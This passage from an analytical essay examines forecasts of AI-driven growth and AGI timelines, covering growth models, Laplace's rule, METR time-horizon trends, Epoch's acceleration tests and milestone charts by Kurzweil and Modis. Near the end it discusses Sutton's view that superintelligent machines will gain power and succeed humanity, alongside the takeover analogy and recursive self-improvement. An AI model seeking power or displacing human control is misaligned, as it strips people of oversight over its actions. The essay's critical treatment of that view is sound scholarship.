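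Davidson makes a similar point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the models he finds most plausible, each new idea is harder to find than the last, so the population has to grow exponentially just to keep economic growth steady. These models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, but they also predict acceleration if higher output again leads to a larger population.

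One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that models of the early growth of anything usually stop working at some point, so nobody should puzzle for long over one that did. This is a good reason not to extend the old curve as if nothing had happened, but it doesn't refute the more specific claim that growth would accelerate again if the cause of the earlier acceleration returned.

### Whether AI could restart the loop

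An AI system that could do research would let people turn money into researchers again. A company or government could spend its extra income on chips and electricity, run more copies of the system, and use their discoveries to produce more income. According to Alexander, the systems would not have to be much smarter than humans for this to work, as long as adding more of them kept producing more research.

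That last condition is hard to meet. When a reader suggested that AI was already making researchers more productive, Alexander answered that this might not be enough, because if one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, a second won't necessarily triple it. A tool that helps human researchers gives a single boost, and the number of humans still limits total progress. Acceleration requires AI systems that can also replace the researchers.

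Open Philanthropy reaches a similar conclusion from models that economists designed to explain steady growth. If machines can do nearly everything workers do, these models typically predict explosive growth, which Open Philanthropy defines as world output rising by more than 30% a year. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines, and a shortage of workers no longer slows the process.

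*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that such results depend on an exact assumption about returns. Suppose output depends only on the stock of machines, raised to a power α. If α is even slightly below 1, each new machine adds less output than the last and growth gradually slows. If α is slightly above 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time.

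Whether output ever becomes infinite depends on whether the power α is above 1, but over a century, values slightly above and slightly below 1 give similar results. The growth rate of the machine stock is proportional to the stock raised to the power α − 1, so α − 1 corresponds to *B*. If α is 1.1 and growth starts at 3%, output becomes infinite after 333 years. If α is 0.9, the stock has to grow tenfold before its growth rate falls by a fifth. The more practical questions are whether returns are far above 1, which probably requires AI to improve technology as well as multiply machines, and how fast people can build the machines, since growth could be very fast for decades without accelerating.

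Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Suppose that people must still do 10% of today's work, that AI does the rest for almost nothing, and that the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If everyone moves into the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. Over 25 years, that is growth of 9.6% a year, followed by a slowdown. If people must still do 30% of the work, output can rise only a little more than threefold, or 4.9% a year over the same period. Both rates would be extraordinary for a rich country but fall short of explosive growth. Physical inputs can also limit growth. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

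### What economists forecast in 2026

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only slightly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The median forecast in every group was US economic growth of 2.5% a year. That is higher than the usual official and private forecasts (about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run), but far lower than the growth a hyperbolic curve would eventually produce.

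On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They were also asked to assume rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. Under that assumption, they still expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate output doubles in 20 years, compared with less than three years at 30%.

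The surveyed economists gave several reasons for delay, including slow adoption, an aging population, government responses and infrastructure shortages. They also cited historical base rates and the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. Those base rates come mostly from the period of steady growth, so the survey is not independent evidence that this is the right period to use. It does show that economists find the reasons for delay convincing even when told to assume very capable AI.

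The respondents disagreed much more about the rapid scenario than in their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues also found that differences in long-run forecasts came mainly from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from disagreement about how soon it would arrive. Published estimates vary even more widely. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. The two estimates could both be right, because Acemoglu's assumes that AI can profitably take over only a limited set of tasks.

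## Where the count starts: AI research since 1956 and AI progress since 2019

Forecasts of explosive growth assume AI that can replace most human labor, so it matters how soon such AI might arrive. Forecasters can make a rough estimate from how long researchers have been trying to build it, even without knowing how AI works, or they can extend the trend in measurements of recent progress. With both methods, a later starting year has usually made advanced AI look closer.

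### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On those assumptions, after *n* failures in a row the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next *k* trials all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

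(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *k*)/(*n* + *k* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

Suppose that each year without AGI counts as one failed trial. Here AGI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. At the end of 2026, the rule gives:

| Count starts | Years without success | Chance in the next 10 years | Even chance by |
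|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago, with early technology | 10,000 | 0.1% | 12,027 |
| 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| 2012, when AlexNet showed what neural networks could do | 14 | 40% | 2041 |

The rule always gives an even chance that the wait will last about as long again as it already has, so the figures in the last column depend almost entirely on which starting year the forecaster picks.

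The ten-thousand-year count is easy to reject because it treats years when nobody was trying to build AGI, such as those of ancient Egypt, as failed attempts. Starting in 2012 instead discards 56 years in which researchers did try. Someone could defend that choice by arguing that early researchers lacked the necessary computing power, so their failures are weak evidence about today's chances. That may be right, but it is a claim about causes, which the rule can't be used to test.

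### Davidson's refinement

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule from 1956 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He did not trust the result because the same rule implies that the founders of AI had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, from 91% with one-year trials to 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

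After decades of failure, the length of a trial has little effect on the estimate. Counting the time since 1956 as 840 months instead of 70 years changes the estimate for the next decade only from 12.3% to 12.5%. The excessive optimism at the start matters more because it carries over into every later estimate.

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose four inputs: the start date, what counts as a trial, the chance that the very first trial succeeds, and how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, his preferred setting for the last input gives this chance of success within *k* more trials:

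*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. For the ten years after 2026, the formula gives:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-trial probability is low, the start date has little effect on the result. A person who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from whether 14 or 70 years have passed without it. The result then depends mainly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson had to choose using reference classes.

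One reference class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. He listed 11 scientific and technological advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was technologies that transform work and society, which are much rarer. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, which implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

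He also tried counting research effort or computation instead of years. In those versions, a trial is a given percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, or in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials than the calendar suggests. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
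|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

After weighting these versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was weak evidence against it arriving soon. Anyone who gave it much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

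These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI already was, and in 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high. By November 2026 the same omission made them look too low. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized and is improving faster. This revision is consistent with his original approach, which treated the prior as a starting point that other evidence could change.

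RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes AGI forecasting methods as nascent, with short track records. It also says historical analogies are of limited value because AGI has no precedent. This is a serious criticism of Davidson's method, whose most important input comes from historical analogies. The review finds more predictive value in some trends, such as the growth of computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware.

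### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the task time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates this. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A system with a two-hour horizon typically needs much less than two hours for a task that takes a human two hours.

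METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the doubling time again for several windows:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
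| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Dropping the first five years more than halves the doubling time. The new set of tasks also made the line steeper by lowering the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 and raising those for some recent models.

A month-long task is a useful target because the RAND review suggests that forecasters who expect a long wait should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has warned since May that its January task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so 12 hours is a reasonable starting point. A working month is about 170 hours, or 3.8 doublings away. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to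 66 hours, so the table also gives dates for both ends:

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | From 5.3 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2028 | October 2026 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | November 2027 | August 2026 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | April 2027 | June 2026 |

The choice of window moves the central date by about 13 months, and uncertainty about the starting point matters at least as much. The window matters more for a more distant target. Starting from 12 hours, the slowest rate reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in January 2030, and the fastest reaches it in November 2027, 26 months earlier. All of these dates are for a 50% chance of success, well short of reliable work.

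Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, found that relying on the longer window can make forecasts too low. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speedup. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative, despite the estimate's wide confidence interval.

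### Whether the ruler is even

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far errors in the human completion times could distort the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon were off by that factor, the doubling time would stay the same, but the projected date for month-long tasks would move by about eight months at the slowest doubling rate and three and a half months at the fastest.

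The slope is less reliable if some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models crossed this easy stretch recently enough that it can distort a trend measured over a short window. METR puts the time horizon of the 2023 versions of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes. Some of the speedup since 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale probably doesn't explain all of it, because the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, doubling roughly every 113 days.

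### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tried to find out whether progress had really sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks merged into one scale | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
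| A math index | Several math benchmarks | Yes |
| An index from WeirdML V2 | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which for METR's measure means a constant doubling time. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five could grow steadily steeper, and one of them was hyperbolic.

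Epoch scored each curve on data not used to fit it. For METR's horizon, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its error on later ones. They then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. They had decided in advance to give most weight to errors in the six months after each cutoff, and they also checked whether removing a few data points would change which curve scored best.

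On the three measures that accelerated, the two-line version did best overall. Reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The test shows that a forecaster who noticed the new kind of model and began a new line for it would have made better forecasts afterward. It doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the speedup, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before any existed.

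Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test can't distinguish between some curves that later diverge widely. Suppose one horizon doubles every 120 days. Another also takes 120 days to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After six months, the first has grown 2.8-fold and the second 2.9-fold. After three years, the first has doubled nine times and the second 23 times, and about three and a half months later the second reaches infinity.

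Epoch's index has kept rising. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. Epoch had previously reported a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster rate is based on only two models, one of them a new record, so it probably overstates the speedup.

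### Tasks that a computer can check

The three measures on which progress sped up focus mostly on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. WeirdML V2 also involves programming, but recent training has not focused on its unusual restrictions. Progress on it did not speed up, but this is weak evidence because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

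Later results support the warning. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when AI systems designed tests for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

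In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes there 80% of the time. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

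The difference in level is not very surprising, because METR says that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Naam's evidence about the rate of growth would be more damaging, because a widening gap would make the trend a poor guide to real work, while a constant one would only push back the forecast date. But that evidence covers only four months, a shorter window than any in METR's table.

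### A change of method or noise

A short window is better when the process that produces the data has changed, as it did with reasoning models. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each question. Forecasters could see this change without looking at a trend line, and it gave them a reason to expect faster progress on tasks that a computer can check. Three separate measures later showed this faster progress. Including models from 2019 in the average makes the estimate steadier but mixes in results from a method that developers have since improved.

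The cause of a speedup also affects how long it is likely to last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fast trend to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. That spending started low and can't keep growing so quickly once it takes up a large part of the computing budget. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. If that happens, the trend from the short window would fit the past two years but overestimate growth over the next two. Models would still keep their earlier gains, and two years of doubling every three and a half months makes the horizon about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

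Without a known change of method, it is easy to mistake noise in a short window for acceleration. Suppose the horizon's true doubling time is seven months, but the first reading of the horizon is half the true value and the last is double. These errors shorten the apparent doubling time to 5.9 months over a six-year window, but to 3.2 months over a one-year window. If the errors go the other way, the horizon seems to have shrunk during that one year.

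Estimates for single years have also shifted in practice. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Using later models and a different set of tasks, METR estimated 89 days for the two years together. Greenblatt had also seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by that August, but it did not.

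The most dramatic forecasts of late 2026 use a window of about a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Its main result, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

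A known change of method supports this window, since AI had not done much AI research before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the change contributed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the public data also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That rate is within METR's range, so progress has sped up on both readings. Their implications for the coming years differ because moving to a larger model raises the line once, whereas AI that keeps improving AI research would keep making it steeper.

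## Stories in which history has a direction

METR's trend line covers seven years, but some of the best-known claims about AI cover billions of years and present AI as the point toward which evolution and technology have been heading. Such a teleological narrative describes history as moving toward an end point that explains the steps before it. An acorn develops toward an oak because its genes direct its growth, and the narrative treats history as if it developed in the same way.

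Stories in which history has a direction often come with a graph, so readers can mistake them for a measured trend or a causal model. A measured trend is a series of figures collected in the same way over time, such as the number of transistors on a chip. A causal model explains a change by its cause. Kremer's model, for example, links population to the supply of ideas. A trend fails if the next figure is far from the line, and a causal model predicts a slowdown if its cause disappears. A story is much harder to test, because the person telling it can describe any setback as temporary.

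### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. As Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage.
2. Technology continues biological evolution, because evolution created humans and humans create technology.
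3. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially in technology, as it did in living things.

Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he considers it inevitable.

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) supports his "law of accelerating returns" with a chart of milestones such as the first mammals, the wheel and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

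The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that a line can't validly be extended this way when the time axis is logarithmic, and that these charts were meant only to show that change had sped up in the past.

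This is a large concession, because it means that the billions of years on the chart don't support the dates 2029 and 2045. Those dates need other evidence, such as Kurzweil's graphs of computing power and his estimate that reproducing a human brain takes 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about 13 years to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but rejects the labels on Kurzweil's graph that match levels of computing power to the brains of various animals. Moore's law is not evidence of where those labels belong, or of whether a computer with a brain's processing power would think like one.

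### Why the line is always straight

One of Kurzweil's charts uses data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who does not believe in the Singularity. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he pooled 302 milestones from various timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. One source was a biology professor's class assignment, and another was a list of Modis's own guesses. He assumed all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the wait until the next one. Under these assumptions a shorter wait always means more change, so the acceleration comes entirely from how closely the list-makers spaced their events.

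Modis ends by doubting the spacing of the events on his list. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on it because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. People know more about recent events, so they list more of them.

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), works out what this habit does to the chart. Somebody living in 1600 could have listed many momentous events from the century before, which a modern list-maker would reduce to "the Reformation." Suppose that list-makers in every period choose milestones 1, 2, 4, 8 years back, and so on:

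| Years before the chart | Wait until the next milestone | Date, if drawn in 1800 | Date, if drawn in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 years | 1736 | 1962 |
| 32 | 16 years | 1768 | 1994 |
| 16 | 8 years | 1784 | 2010 |
| 8 | 4 years | 1792 | 2018 |
| 4 | 2 years | 1796 | 2022 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1798 | 2024 |

The wait from each milestone to the next is always half the earlier one's age, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Both list-makers draw the same line and conclude that history is accelerating toward their own year. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the Technium essay that Kurzweil was replying to.

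The table shows that the chart would look the same whether or not change had sped up, so it doesn't prove that change has been steady. Answering the question takes evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of great events. World output is one such measure, and its growth did speed up over the long run. Patents are another, because officials record them at the time. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) found that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since 1800, but more slowly after about 1860. A patent is not a milestone, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no sign of invention heading toward infinity.

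### Two lists that agree on a date

The strongest defense of the milestone charts comes from big history, which studies everything from the Big Bang to the present as one process. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared Modis's list with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The two men had worked separately and had no sources in common. Korotayev fitted a curve to each list, with *t* as the calendar year:

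Modis: milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

Panov: milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)

Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation, and the two reach infinity within two years of each other. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity.

But the invented milestones in the table above follow almost the same formula, with a rate of 2 divided by the number of years before the chart. Modis and Panov read different books, but both compiled their lists in the early 2000s. If both remembered recent events in more detail, that alone would make their curves agree. On a scale of four billion years, 2027 and 2029 are almost indistinguishable from the dates when they compiled their lists.

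The date is also much less certain than the fit suggests. According to the formula, the time from any milestone to that date is 2.054 times the wait until the next milestone. In Modis's list, 997 years separate Greek democracy and the Buddha from the fall of Rome, which puts the date at about 1610. The 901 years from the fall of Rome to the Renaissance put it at about 2410. Errors of this size hardly show on a graph that covers billions of years.

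Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism that could produce such curves, in which people invent things by combining what already exists. Ten elements allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. When they fitted this model to the lists, each milestone raised the rate of new ones by 67% in Modis's list and 84% in Panov's. The mechanism makes sense for tools, but Modis's milestones also include an asteroid collision and the fall of Rome, which people can't combine into new inventions.

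Bellina and colleagues do not trust the dates either. Their model reaches infinity only when they treat time as continuous rather than as a series of separate steps. They add that if Charlemagne had fitted such a curve to world population, he would have expected it to reach infinity in 300 years, while Napoleon would have expected the same in 30.

Even people who accept the curve disagree about what follows. Korotayev expects change to start slowing down around the date when Kurzweil expects machines to match people. Modis fitted both an accelerating curve and one that levels off. The accelerating curve predicted milestones on the scale of the internet in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022, which plainly did not happen. The curve that levels off puts the next milestone in 2033 and the fastest change in the history of the universe in the mid-1990s. The mid-1990s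 date is suspicious too, because that is when Modis was gathering his first ideas on the subject.

### The argument from past progress

A more widespread story has no singularity in it. The psychologist Steven Pinker tells it at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and the investor Marc Andreessen applies it to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In its simplest form it has three premises:

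1. Over the past two centuries, science and technology have made people much healthier, safer and richer.
2. People feared many of the new technologies, and their worst fears did not come true.
3. AI is another technology of this kind.

In one story, life has improved over time and past fears of new technology were mostly mistaken, so fear of AI is probably misplaced too. The first premise is mostly right, since life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70. Andreessen relies heavily on the second, and compares worry about AI to moral panics over electric light, cars and radio. Pinker, who is more careful, does not think progress is automatic and gives separate reasons to doubt that AI will take over. One is that intelligence need not come with a desire to dominate.

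The second premise is weaker than it sounds because many warnings about hazards proved right, and a short record of surviving dangerous inventions rules out very little. Averages can also rise despite rare disasters. Life expectancy, for example, rose over the twentieth century even though two world wars killed tens of millions of people.

The argument also leaves out how people achieved the progress. Modis shows that car accidents killed about 24 of every 100,000 Americans a year for some six decades from the mid-1920s, although the number of cars kept growing. He believes that society regulates such dangers without anyone intending it, and that if Ralph Nader had not campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, somebody else would have. That may be true, but somebody still had to campaign. Modis himself writes that public anger over a peak in deaths led to the seat belt law. The death rate is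 now about half its old level. Modis attributes the decline after 1980 to air travel, but Americans drive more per person now than they did then.

Past progress came partly from people heeding warnings, so it is a poor reason to ignore them. An optimist can fairly reply that people have often responded to warnings in time and may do so with AI. This is the best version of the argument from past progress. It works well for visible, repeated harms such as car deaths, but much less well for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" in the same past rather than a steady march.

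### Machines as the next stage

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks machines will succeed humanity and that people should welcome it. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said people should embrace it with courage and pride. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop and thinks they will be an "unalloyed good."

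In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to expect succession:

1. No government or organization decides for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

These are causal claims, and people can dispute them on the evidence. They also closely resemble the argument that AI could do to humans what humans did to gorillas. Russell and Sutton differ less over what might happen than over whether to welcome it. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas questioned the link between intelligence and power in response to an earlier presentation by Sutton. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he liked Sutton's ecological view of technology but thought it clashed with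 the habit of equating intelligence with dominance.

Even if all four claims are true, they do not make succession good. Death is inevitable too, and people still have reason to postpone it. Inevitability also leaves open when machines take over, what they value and what happens to the people alive at the time, all of which safety research and regulation try to influence. A supporter might say that machines could carry on human knowledge and ideals, as children do. That would be a reason to welcome such machines, but whether people build them depends on choices they have yet to make.

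### Reading the past backward

The historian Herbert Butterfield criticized stories like these in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He objected to historians who studied the past with reference to the present and sorted its people into those who helped progress and those who resisted it. Such historians credited Protestant reformers with religious liberty, although Martin Luther and his Catholic opponents each wanted to enforce what they saw as the true religion. Toleration was an unintended result of a long conflict that neither side could win.

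The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related objection about evolution in *Full House* (1996). Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had far more room to become complex than to become simpler. Suppose many lineages start at a complexity of zero, and at each step every lineage moves up or down one unit at random but can't go below zero. Their average complexity is 7.5 after 100 steps and about 79 after 10,000, although nothing pushes them upward. The most common value is still zero, just as most living things are still bacteria.

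Kurzweil's chart counts the arrival of primates and humans among its milestones. The biologist PZ Myers, quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), objected that the ancestors of cows passed through similar stages for most of the same period, and asked whether cows were also on course for the Singularity. The chart seems to lead to humans because a person chose to follow the human branch of evolution.

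Some biologists think Gould overstated the role of chance. Simon Conway Morris points out that eyes and other complex features have evolved separately many times, so intelligence may have been likely to appear somewhere. If so, some causes favor intelligence, and a forecaster can ask whether they are still at work.

We can't answer that question just by knowing that history led to the present, because every present has a history that led to it. In 1913 a European could look back on a century of growing wealth without a continent-wide war and tell a convincing story of progress toward peace. That story would have fitted the past equally well whether or not war was coming, so it was no evidence against war.

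A historical trend toward an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is good. Many parasites evolved from free-living ancestors, but that doesn't make infection desirable. The fall in child deaths counts as progress because people want their children to live, and they would want that even if child deaths were rising.

### Trends that have predicted well

Some long trends deserve a forecaster's trust. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The revised rate held for decades. People could count the transistors and understood well why their number was growing, and chip makers planned their investments around the trend.

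Modis had a similar success with AIDS. In the late 1980s, forecasts of its spread ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. He fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to US data up to 1988, and predicted that AIDS would peak at about 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s. Later figures matched his prediction. Modis credits a "subconscious collective concern," but much of that concern was conscious. People heard the warnings and changed their behavior, and blood banks screened donors. His curve was fitted to deaths in a country that was already responding, and it would probably have failed if the response had stopped. It also didn't cover other countries, where tens of millions of people went on to die.

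The same kind of curve has produced wrong forecasts elsewhere. Modis thought internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, but it is now over 90% in both places. His estimates also depend on the time window. A curve fitted to world population since 1900 is already flattening, while one fitted to the past 2,000 years levels off around 2700 at 1.75 trillion people.

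Kurzweil's record is harder to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable. His prediction that AI will match people by 2029 is more specific, and recent AI progress makes it look far less outlandish than it did in 2005. If it comes true, that will support his extrapolation from computing trends, but not the chart that starts billions of years ago, which he agrees nobody should extend.

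## Whether this century is unusually important

People in many periods have thought their own was decisive. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to crush his rivals at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages." Some people now think that how humanity handles AI over the next few decades will settle the rest of history. A sceptic can object to this without studying AI. If humanity has a very long past and future, only one of its centuries can be the most important, and it is unlikely to be this one.

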